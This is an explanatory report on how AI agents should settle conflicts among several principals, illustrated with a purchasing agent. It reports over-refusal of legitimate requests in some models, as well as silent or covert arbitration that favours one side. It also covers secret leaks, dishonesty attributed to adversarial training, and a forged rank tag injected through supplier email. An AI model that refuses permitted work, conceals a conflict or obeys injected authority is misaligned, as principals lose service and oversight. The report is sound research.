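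Without curtailment, the program drops the cap and the weekday rule entirely. The company would lose its monthly limit on all purchases because of a clash that occurs only in busy months. The rules the program keeps still conflict, because they include the duty to reorder, the supplier list and the ban on S. Each line in the graph can join only two rules, so the graph can't represent a conflict that arises only when three rules are combined.

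Curtailment restores the cap with an exception, which should cover only the reorder. Under Joyce's definition, however, the agent ignores the weaker rule whenever the stronger one applies and the agent can follow it. Read literally, this suspends the cap for every purchase while a reorder is due, so the agent could also buy €8,000 of bearings.

Joyce proves that the kept set is always "admissible", which in argumentation theory means that no two kept rules conflict and that any rule attacking a kept rule is itself attacked by a kept rule. The second condition holds automatically because Joyce treats every conflict as mutual. A second proof shows that step 3 leaves out no rule compatible with the kept ones. Neither proof guarantees that the program keeps as many rules as possible. In one graph of six rules, choosing a colour from the best colouring keeps two rules, although three are compatible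 with one another.

In tests on random graphs of 16 rules, choosing the largest colour kept about as many rules as a search for the largest conflict-free set. Scoring by priority kept slightly fewer, but step 3 made up most of the difference. Step 3 did not change how often the kept rules outranked the conflicting rules that the program had dropped. Tests on random graphs can't show whether managers would accept the choices.

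A developer should also check the formulas before using them. Joyce defines recency as preferring the later rule, but the printed formula gives points to the earlier one. In the purchasing example, the printed formula would keep the cap and the weekday rule and drop the duty. The printed formula for specificity also seems to favour the more general rule, if a rule's antecedents are a list of its conditions.

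### Weighing violations under uncertainty

Kasenberg and Scheutz take the size of a violation into account. At every step, their cleaning robot can suspend any norm at a cost equal to that norm's weight, and it looks for the plan with the lowest expected total:

cost = Σₜ γᵗ × (combined weight of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ is 0.99 in the tests, so later violations count slightly less. The robot has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and don't let people get hurt (40,000).

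| Situation | Cost of each option | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but dries in three steps | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Waits |
| Broken glass, and the robot can't warn anyone | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuums |
| Broken glass, and the robot can warn a person who is on the phone | Warn and leave it: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

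In the second case, a person has a 12.5% chance of entering the room at each step, so the penalty for leaving the glass is 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. In the third, the person has an 80% chance of still being on the phone when the robot arrives, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The penalty for leaving the room dirty forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

That last decision depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ were 0.995, the penalty for a permanently dirty room would be 200 and the total would be 203.98, so the robot would vacuum the glass and damage itself, even with the same priorities. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future violations is debatable.

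The same approach could handle the third reorder. Suppose the company gives breaking the cap a weight of 50, each day's delay to the reorder a weight of 4, and a stopped line a weight of 300. The budget resets in 10 days. Ignoring the discount, waiting has a total weight of 40, which is less than 50, so the agent waits. If there is also a 10% chance that the line will stop in the meantime, the total rises to 70 and the agent orders. If the budget reset in two days, the total would be at most 38 even with the same risk, so the agent would wait.

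The drawback is that weights make a prohibition conditional. The director said that the agent must not exceed €20,000, but under the weights it may do so if that is worth 50. A very high weight can partly restore the prohibition. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for suspending a norm for ever is 100 times its weight, so if the cap's weight is more than 100 times that of all the other norms combined, the agent will never choose a plan that is certain to break the cap, though it might still accept a small risk of breaking it. Each manager would also have a reason to exaggerate the weight of their own rules.

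The agent needs all the weights and the probability of every outcome in advance, including the chance that the line will stop. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Since each norm can be kept or suspended, six norms give 64 combinations at each step, and 20 give more than a million.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in four scenarios, each with two rooms and at most four norms. The robot behaved as its weights implied, which shows that the planning works on small problems. The tests can't show how a company should choose its weights, so the finance director and the operations manager would still have to agree on how many days of delay are worth €2,500.

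## How language models behave when their principals disagree

Many companies give an agent its mandates as text in the prompt. The language model then has to apply any settlement rule itself, or improvise if nobody has written one. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well models do this.

Developers already train models to follow a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. The system message, where the company deploying the agent puts its instructions, outranks the user, and the user outranks text that a tool returns, such as a web page. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested how well 32 model configurations follow this ranking in 2,688 scenarios, and compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The average was 84.6% when a user contradicted the system message and 69.6% when the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output. All three authors work for HiddenLayer, a security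 vendor.

This hierarchy doesn't help the purchasing agent much, because all three managers' mandates would probably be in the same system message. To rank the managers, the company needs finer levels than system, user and tool.

### Up to twelve ranks in one prompt

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models can follow such a ranking. They tagged instructions with rank numbers and told the model to follow the lower-numbered instruction when instructions conflict. In one coding task, the rank 1 instruction calls for an MIT licence notice, rank 2 for an Apache notice and rank 10 for no notice, so the model should include the MIT notice.

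The benchmark has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model is given 12 style instructions, with up to 12 ranks, for writing a short Python program. On average, 9.8 pairs of these instructions conflict, and six instructions prevail. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions, with up to seven ranks, to the prompts of 46 real agents. To pass a task, a model must follow every prevailing instruction, and in the coding tasks its program must also work.

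Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, at 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. These are some of the results for the coding tasks:

| Model | Program works | Every prevailing style instruction satisfied | Task passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% | 67.9% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 65.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.6% | 58.8% | 53.9% |
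| GPT-5.6-Sol | 91.3% | 57.9% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.5% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.4% | 54.1% | 50.4% |

The scores understate how often models follow individual instructions, because one mistake fails the whole task. A model that satisfied each of the six prevailing instructions 90% of the time, independently, would satisfy all six in 0.9⁶ = 53% of tasks, which is about Opus 5's score. The newer models did no better than their predecessors, though the comparison isn't exact because GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 ran with a setting that makes replies more random.

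Accuracy fell as Zhang and colleagues added ranks. Between 6 and 12 ranks, the drop ranged from 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the tasks with 6 ranks had no conflicts and half as many instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding ranks from the effect of introducing conflicts. Three managers who occasionally disagree should be easier to handle than 12 ranks and ten conflicts, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

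Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on the coding tasks from 15.5% with none to 60.9% at high effort. The notation also mattered, although it shouldn't have. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores, where the higher score wins, GPT-5.4's performance fell by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0. When they then shifted the scores by at most 3 without changing their order, GPT-5.4's result flipped between pass and fail in 16.4% of tasks. Some of these flips may be ordinary variation between runs, though a program that compares two numbers would have given the same answer every time.

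The test uses plain conflicts that no attacker has tried to disguise. It assigns ranks at random, so it doesn't cover how a company should assign them. The checks are also imperfect. A person reviewed 100 of the constraints that a language model had generated and found that 81 of the checks matched their instruction, 11 were unclear and 8 were wrong.

### Position, role and label

A model may obey the system message over the user because the system message comes first, because the chat format marks it as a system message, or because its wording identifies it as company policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated these effects with a benchmark called WhoWins.

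Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from three families on 1,080 scenarios. Each scenario has up to five instructions, only one of which can be followed, such as five ways to capitalise a field name. The instructions come from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. The researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only how each instruction reached the model. They ran the models with reasoning on and off where possible, for a total of 26 configurations. A program scored all 1,887,356 replies without using a language model.

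Position had the clearest effect. When two conflicting lines shared one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line. When the lines were in separate messages, that share was only 23% to 63%, and in 16 of the 26 configurations models followed the later line more often than the first.

Suppose a developer pastes the mandates into one system message, with the finance director's "order only from S or T" above the operations manager's instruction to order from U. If models treat mandates the way they treat these short lines, they will usually follow the director, or the manager if the developer swaps the two paragraphs. This resembles XACML's first-applicable rule, except that nobody chose it and the model doesn't apply it every time. It is also the reverse of the legal rule that a later law overrides an earlier one. If the manager sends her instruction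 as a separate chat message instead, the director may lose the advantage, although neither person's authority has changed.

The system message gave much less protection than the instruction hierarchy promises. This table shows how often the operator's line prevailed when it came first, in the system message or its equivalent, and a conflicting line came later:

| Model family | Conflicts won by the operator's line |
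|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 63% and 76% |

OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models to rank system messages first, developer messages second and user messages third, so their better results suggest that such training helps. But the models also use a different chat format, and they often took no action. With those replies included, the larger model followed the operator in 51% of cases and the smaller one in 35%.

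In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's instruction did even worse in a real system message than as the same labelled text in a user message, by 6 to 49 points across all 26 configurations. This doesn't prove that the system role itself weakens an instruction, because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which have no such tools.

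Laddha and colleagues also tested explicit ranks. With reasoning, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the ranking in 95% of decisions, up from 76% without it. However, when replies that acted on neither instruction counted as failures, no configuration followed the ranking in 95% of usable replies, even with only two ranks.

A company can't predict the outcome of a three-way conflict by testing its managers' instructions only in pairs. Two models can have identical results on every pair and still choose different winners among three. WhoWins includes sets of three and five instructions, but every two instructions in a set conflict. Neither WhoWins nor the benchmark with 12 ranks covers a conflict like the purchasing agent's in late March, where any two of the three mandates are compatible but all three together are not.

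The instructions in WhoWins are mostly single lines written by Claude Opus 5 agents. All the models it tests have open weights. A longer mandate or a closed model could give different results.

### Conflicts that go unreported

Laddha and colleagues used a keyword search and found that at most 2.92% of the replies that chose between two instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged. The manager whose instruction the model didn't follow would usually not find out from the reply.

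In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) measured how often models acknowledge a conflict in their instructions. They told models to adopt two opposed roles at once, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. When asked directly whether both roles could be satisfied, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of replies. When the models had a task to do, only 22% of replies stated the conflict, while 36% mentioned some tension and 42% didn't acknowledge it at all.

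In 45% of the task replies, the model took one side, and in 30% it appeared to compromise, but 35% of those compromises leaned towards one role. In the buyer-and-seller pair, 48% of all replies clearly favoured the buyer and 14% the seller. An agent serving both sides of a sale could therefore consistently favour one while seeming to balance their interests.

Given the gap between 72% and 22%, a developer could ask the model to look for conflicts before it starts work. The experiment doesn't show how often this would raise false alarms, because all eight pairs of roles were opposed. Another language model classified the replies, and the five models tested were small or mid-sized, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

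### Several users with different authority

Chat formats generally have a single "user" role, so when several people share an agent, the software usually puts their names into the text. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in this setup on three kinds of task.

In the first, users with authority levels from 1 to 10 send requests that may conflict. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models, while an engineer asks to continue. The model has to decide which requests to accept and then carry them out. Yang and colleagues score the choice with the F₁ measure:

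F₁ = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (requests accepted + valid requests)

If two of three requests are valid and the model accepts all three, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 80%. A model can therefore score 80% without settling any conflicts.

In the second task, the model guards confidential information, such as salaries, and has to serve authorised users while refusing others who claim false authority or apply pressure. In the third, it schedules a meeting among people whose availability it may have to ask for. These are the scores out of 100 for some of the newer models:

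| Model | Choosing requests (F₁) | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The best models chose well between requests, but conflict still made them worse at carrying out the ones they accepted. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when the users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. GPT-5.6-Sol also protected information almost perfectly, but gave poor service to people entitled to that information. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

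Meetings were the hardest task. In a control experiment with four older models, a single organiser gave the same constraints on everyone's behalf, and success rose by 15 to 32 points. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in keeping track of who wants what.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies on the first task. One added a register of each user's identity and authority to the prompt, along with a procedure for settling conflicts. It raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and the changes for two other models were within the margin of error. The other removed all requests from lower-ranking users before the prompt reached the model. It raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.3 points and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 5.2, though that drop could be chance. Filtering can simplify the decision, but it may also remove context that the model needs.

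Job titles can also reduce a model's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy dropped by 6.7 points when the most junior title carried the highest authority and the prompt explained why. The other three models weren't affected. A company that gives a junior buyer the final decision on a budget should check that its agent doesn't defer to the directors.

The people and scenarios are synthetic, and another language model plays the users in the second and third tasks. Replacing that model with a weaker one lowered meeting success by 3 to 28 points. The authority levels are part of the test, and Yang and colleagues don't recommend ranking people by seniority in real deployments.

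### Loyalty in front of a counterparty

An agent can also deal with people who aren't its principals. If the purchasing agent negotiates with the supplier, S, then S may ask it to reveal the highest price it can pay. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations that test whether an agent stays loyal in this position.

They distinguish six kinds of failure. In the first five, the agent reveals a private fact, gives in under pressure, hints that its principal is desperate, puts a secret into a document, or mishandles a third party's confidential information. The sixth is refusing a legitimate request from its own principal, such as a request to summarize the principal's notes. Without that category, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

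On the 36 core conversations, nine of the 13 models failed in at most 19.5% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46.0%, GPT-5-mini in 53.6%, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%. The last three failed mostly by wrongly refusing requests, which they did in 67% of runs, while they leaked information in 3%. The nine better models wrongly refused a request in 14% of runs and leaked information in 12%.

Li and Shi then wrote a prompt with seven rules, which include treating the counterparty as a stranger and never offering the principal's private limit. It cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12% but made little difference to Claude Sonnet, and it didn't help the three models that refused too much. Some models also began to mistake the principal for the counterparty. On 12 conversations designed to provoke this, the prompt led to 9 wrongful refusals. Tagging each message with the reader's identity cut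 the number to 3.

Li and Shi also trained two models with 8 billion parameters to behave loyally, using several methods. Each improvement on one kind of failure made another worse, and they conclude that the trade-off between leaks and refusals is structural. Their evidence for such a general limit is thin, since it comes mostly from small models and 36 conversations. GLM-5.3 scored above 92 on both protecting information and serving authorised users in Yang and colleagues' test, although that test doesn't involve negotiation.

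Li and Shi also cite some evidence from a larger model. Anthropic reported that training Claude Opus 4.7 to withstand adversarial agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

PrincipalBench has only one principal per conversation, so it doesn't test disagreements between principals. The counterparties are language models, which may be easier to resist than a skilled human negotiator. Li and Shi didn't test the same models in ordinary conversations with one user, so GPT-5 may have been cautious in general. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone.

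### Should the model apply the ranking?

The case for relying on training is that models already do much of this well. The best configuration in IH-Benchmark reached 97.8%, three models scored about 97 when choosing between users' requests, and reasoning improved results on explicit ranks. A model can also interpret instructions that nobody has turned into rules.

The first argument against is that models still make errors. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of test episodes that put a policy at risk when it hadn't seen the policy. With the policy in its prompt, it still did so in 14.8% of episodes in familiar domains and 13.2% in new ones. GPT-6-luna and two other models, each used as a separate guard, let violations through in 10% to 17% of episodes. A guard trained for the job reduced this to about 8%, which is still far too high for a spending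 limit.

Even a model that never misread a ranking could be fooled by a forged one, because a rank in the prompt is only text. Suppose S sends an email containing a purchase request tagged as rank 1. The model has no signature to check, so it must judge from context whether the tag is genuine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but leave it to later research. A proxy like Racioppi's, which accepts only signed mandates, would ignore the tag.

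Several designs therefore put the decision in ordinary code. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls policies in a prompt "Pretty Please" policies, useful for guiding a model but unsuitable for enforcement. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) places a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The data owner sets the maximum access at the checkpoint, and the agent's own policy can only narrow it. A checkpoint that enforced the finance director's monthly cap would block the third reorder, whichever manager's paragraph came first in the prompt.

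Code also produces errors, though consistent ones. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses logical rules to vet tools, cautions that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because the rules may be incomplete. None of the systems surveyed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) has a proof that it enforces its policies correctly. Strict rules can also hinder legitimate work. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates instructions into Cedar policies and reports friction in field tests, so it adds a softer check on whether a policy fits what the user meant.

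With code, too, someone must first choose the rule for settling conflicts. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect several people, lists resolving conflicts among principals as a future direction, while controls on identity and access already exist.

A system can combine the two approaches. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model reads the context and converts it into values from a fixed list, and rules then determine whether the action is allowed. A language model also drafts the rules, and a solver searches them for gaps and conflicts. Similarly, the purchasing agent's model could identify an email as being about an order for bearings, while the proxy determines whether the order may go out. The rules could still give the wrong result if the model misreads the context, so the supplier and the amount should come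 from the order itself.

This division is the better choice for orders and payments, because a tool call has definite arguments that code can check. It doesn't work as well for conversation. A proxy can block a €9,000 order, but it can't reliably detect that the agent has hinted to S that the company is desperate for parts. Preventing such hints depends on the model's training. The developer can still keep the €8,000 limit secret by storing it in the proxy and leaving it out of the prompt, since the model can't reveal a figure it has never seen. The agent would then discover the limit only when the proxy refused an order, and the refusal would have to leave out the amount.

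## Who should decide between principals

Someone must have the authority to set the rules that settle conflicts between principals. For example, if a company lets denials override permissions, a disagreement between the finance director and the operations manager is settled in favor of whichever one forbids the action. When no rule covers a conflict, or the rule gives a result that the company can't accept, an arbiter has to decide the case.

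Ferreira forbids the agent from silently averaging conflicting preferences, but leaves open which rules are legitimate when principals disagree and how to audit those rules.

Averaging two principals' requirements can violate both, even though it looks fair. In the third reorder, the operations manager requires 150 units and the director's cap leaves room for 100. An agent that split the difference would order 125 units for €6,250, bringing the month's total to €21,250. That breaks the cap and still leaves the factory 25 units short. Averaging preferences does less visible harm because it breaks no limit, but the managers are then even less likely to notice that the agent made a choice for them.

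There are six plausible arbiters:

| Arbiter | Authority over the parties | Knowledge of the case | Interest in the outcome | Speed | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common superior | Full, within one company | A good overview, less detail | Sometimes | Hours | The board |
| The principals, by agreement | Each over their own mandate | The best | Strong, on both sides | Minutes, or never | Their superior |
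| The model's developer, through a published order | Over the model only | None | In its own rank | Immediate | Customers and regulators |
| The agent | None, unless someone grants it | Wide, but possibly wrong | Hard to tell | Immediate | Nobody directly |
| A vote or a sum of preferences | Whatever the voters accepted in advance | Only what the voters report | The voters' own | Hours | Nobody in particular |
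| An arbitrator or a court | From a contract or the law | Little at first | None, normally | Days to years | Higher courts, within limits |

### What the law says about several principals

In law, the company is the only principal, and the three managers are its agents, or "coagents" in the terms of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Each manager's power to create and revoke a mandate for the software comes from the company. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from the people the principal has designated. The legal question for the third reorder is therefore whom the company has designated to decide on this kind of spending. The answer may be in a board resolution or a spending policy that nobody has shown to the software.

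Real cases of several principals come under sections 3.14 to 3.16. An agent who acts for more than one principal in the same matter is a subagent, an agent for coprincipals, or both. A subagent is someone whom another agent appoints and answers for. The chain of appointment settles most disagreements between a subagent's principals, because the appointing agent's authority comes from the original principal, who can overrule that agent. Coprincipals are two or more persons who appoint one agent for the same transaction or matter. Section 3.16 allows this but doesn't rank one coprincipal above another, so they have to set any ranking in their own agreement.

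The Restatement is stricter when the principals' interests are opposed. Under section 8.03, an agent may not deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party in a transaction connected with the agency. Section 8.04 forbids helping the principal's competitors, and section 8.05 forbids using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. Section 8.06 lets the principal consent to such conduct if the agent acts in good faith, discloses the material facts and deals fairly. The consent must cover a specific act, or a type of act that can be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. An agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must also tell each side about the other, along with anything else that would reasonably affect that side's judgment.

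A human agent who settled a conflict between two such principals without mentioning it would probably breach that last duty, and language models often settle conflicts this way. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the duty would fall on whoever runs the AI agent.

Under Article 1726 of the Italian Civil Code, if several people gave a mandate in a single act and for a matter of common interest, a revocation has no effect unless all of them make it, except where there is just cause. The three managers signed separate mandates on different dates, so even if they were principals in law, the article wouldn't stop any of them from revoking alone. It would matter to three companies that signed one mandate together, but Racioppi's tuple has only one principal and one signature, so it can't express a revocation that needs all three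 companies. The article also doesn't help with conflicting instructions, since it determines only who can end the mandate.

### A common superior or an agreement

Inside one company, a common superior is the obvious arbiter. A chief executive to whom both managers report can raise the cap or cancel the reorder, can weigh €2,500 of extra spending against a stopped production line, and answers to the board for both. The managers also accepted the chief executive's authority when they took their jobs, which largely meets Ferreira's demand for legitimacy.

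However, a superior may be asleep or on a plane when the 24 hours begin. Superiors also know less about the details. The operations manager may know that a second production line uses the same part and can lend 60 units, while the chief executive sees only that stock is low. Superiors aren't always neutral either, since one whose bonus depends on output will tend to find the extra €2,500 reasonable.

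The two managers know the most, so they should have the first chance to decide. They also don't need anyone else's authority, because each can change their own mandate. The director can sign an exception for one order, or the manager can accept 100 units now and 50 in June. If they agree, neither is overruled. They can also trade across several decisions. For example, the director can allow the extra €2,500 in May in return for a smaller reorder in June.

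A manager who prefers what happens without an agreement has little reason to agree. If the agent orders nothing until the managers agree, the director can just not reply. If it orders all 150 units at the deadline, the operations manager can wait until then. An agreement between two managers can also harm a third. In late March, the director and the operations manager might agree to buy from S before the audit, but they have no authority to lift the compliance officer's ban. Negotiation therefore needs a time limit, a superior to take over when it fails, and the consent of everyone whose mandate the agreement would break.

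### The order of authority set by the model's developer

The companies that make language models have already published rankings of their own. In the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI sets the limits. Developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model within both, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The full ranking, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date to September 2025, has five levels:

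1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: rules that OpenAI can set or change through system messages, but developers and users can't override.
3. Developer: instructions from the company that builds the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: weak defaults that a user or the context can override.

The blogger thezvi compared the October text with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions from different levels conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher one. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition.

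This ranking orders kinds of principal and leaves the three managers equal, whether their mandates reach the model in the developer message or in a chat. thezvi reports that, within a level, a later instruction overrides an earlier one. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, gives a rule that first favors explicit instructions over implicit ones, then later instructions over earlier ones.

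The rule suits one person who changes their mind. In an example from the October edition, a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model checks whether the user means to make an exception and, if so, places the order. Thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. A company has a stronger reason to want firm limits, because the finance director's cap is supposed to bind other people. If the model treated the three managers as one user, the operations manager could lift the cap by sending her instruction again.

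Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that deploy Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the ranking isn't strict, since operators can't remove certain protections that users have. The constitution covers principals of equal rank in more detail than OpenAI's ranking does. An operator can tell Claude how much authority each user has, for example by letting one decide on a project's design and another on its resources. If an operator's own instructions conflict, Claude should lean towards the more cautious one.

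The two texts could therefore give different results for the same prompt. If the operations manager wrote last, OpenAI's rule favours the reorder. Anthropic's probably favours the cap, although "cautious" is ambiguous here, because a careful factory manager would consider running out of parts the bigger risk. Neither developer meant these tie-breakers to settle a company's budget disputes. Both texts allow a company to rank its managers in its instructions to the model, and it should do so.

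There is a case for letting the developer's order do more than fill gaps. Everyone can read it before a dispute begins, it takes no effort to apply, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cares whether a factory buys 100 parts or 150. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) also describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI changed some of the text where they disagreed.

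A survey is only consultation, though, and gives the finance director no way to appeal. The developer also has an interest in the ranking, since it puts itself at the top. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that whoever holds the top level can change all the other rules. That power makes sense for safety limits, which a customer shouldn't be able to switch off, but having it doesn't mean the developer knows who controls the parts budget in a particular factory.

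### Letting the agent decide

The agent is always available, and it may have more information than any of its principals. Yang and colleagues note that an agent serving several people can see private information from each of them. For example, the director's messages might show that €10,000 of the May budget will go unused elsewhere, and the manager's messages might show that the line can run for another week. The agent can also decide in one second, which is appealing when the deadline is 24 hours away.

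Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts. Without one, they warn, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively or whichever role is most common. The company can't discipline the agent or take back its salary for a bad decision, and the reasons the agent gives may not be the ones that produced its choice. Ferreira adds that an agent which is compromised, misconfigured or drifting can't be the only authority over its own limits.

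OpenAI's own text argues against giving a model this role. The model should point out consequences that a person may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the person will eventually decide as a decision already made. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes how this applies to agents. Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a maximum budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, which it may not exceed even if doing so would serve the user. In another example, a user has authorised it to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but it must still stop if something about the bank details looks wrong.

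Human agents have slightly more freedom. Article 1711 of the Italian Civil Code lets an agent depart from instructions when circumstances unknown to the principal, which the agent can't report in time, make it reasonable to believe that the principal would have approved. A purchasing agent could rarely rely on such a rule, since it can send a message within seconds. In the third reorder, it would also have to guess what two people who want different things would approve.

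The agent is more useful in preparing the decision and should leave the choice to the managers. It can work out that 100 units still fit within the cap, ask S whether it could deliver the order in two parts, and present these options to them.

### Voting and adding up preferences

A vote seems to avoid the problem of choosing an arbiter, but it runs into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters, each of whom ranks the options. A voting rule turns these rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

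- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

The third reorder shows how majority voting can fail. Suppose the compliance officer also votes. She would prefer to buy nothing more from S this month, but if there has to be an order, she prefers one large delivery to two small ones.

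| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | 150 units now | 100 units now | Wait until June |
| Finance director | 100 units now | Wait until June | 150 units now |
| Compliance officer | Wait until June | 150 units now | 100 units now |

A majority prefers 150 units to 100, a majority prefers 100 units to waiting, and a majority prefers waiting to 150 units. There is no winner. If the company votes in two rounds, the result depends on the order:

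| First round | Winner faces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 units or 100 units | Wait until June | Wait until June |
| 100 units or wait | 150 units | 150 units |
| Wait or 150 units | 100 units | 100 units |

Whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome, and if the software sets it, the company is back to letting the agent decide.

A company can still use voting despite Arrow's theorem if it gives up one of the four conditions. The first is often the easiest to give up. Suppose everyone has a favourite order size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. The compliance officer would then rank waiting first, 100 units second and 150 units last, and 100 units would beat each alternative by two votes to one. Majority voting always produces a winner when the number of voters is odd and their preferences have this shape.

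A more basic problem with voting in this case is that the compliance officer's vote can decide the third reorder, even though she has almost no stake in it now that S has passed its audit. Majority rule also lets any two managers override the third's prohibition, such as the director's ban on spending above €20,000. A vote should therefore cover only options that break nobody's prohibition.

Rankings also leave out how much each person cares. Yang and colleagues describe the alternative formally. The agent chooses the action a with the highest weighted sum

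Σ wᵢUᵢ(a)

among the actions that an explicit policy allows. Uᵢ(a) is the value of the action to principal i, and wᵢ is that principal's weight. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to this sum, because it uses strengths of preference measured on a common scale. But the weights come from outside the formula, so somebody still has to decide how much each principal counts. Yang and colleagues fix them in advance for their tests and leave the general problem to later research.

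The sum also depends on the managers answering honestly. Suppose both state what each option is worth to their departments, their answers get equal weight, and for this calculation the company assumes that enough money can outweigh the cap.

| | 150 units now | 100 units now | Wait until June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | €10,000 | €6,000 | €0 |
| Finance director | −€3,000 | €0 | €0 |
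| Sum | €7,000 | €6,000 | €0 |

On these figures, the agent orders 150 units. If the director claims that breaking the cap would cost €5,000, the sum for 150 units falls to €5,000 and the agent orders 100 instead. The operations manager could then claim that 150 units are worth €12,000, and the agent would go back to ordering 150. Voting rules have a similar problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule that doesn't involve chance and can choose among three or more outcomes either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for lying.

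Payments can restore the incentive to report honestly. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each participant pays whatever their report costs the others. The director's false report of €5,000 changes the order from 150 units to 100, which costs the operations manager €4,000. The director would have to pay that €4,000 to avoid a real cost of €3,000, so telling the truth is better for the director. But managers who don't mind losing money from a departmental account will still exaggerate, and two managers who cooperate can cheat a third.

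In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues look for another way to encourage honesty. In their model, a robot doesn't know what several people want. It learns by watching them make some choices themselves, then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Someone who wants to mislead the robot must first make choices that lower their own payoff. In a second paper that year, they show that honest choices are everyone's best strategy if people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions.

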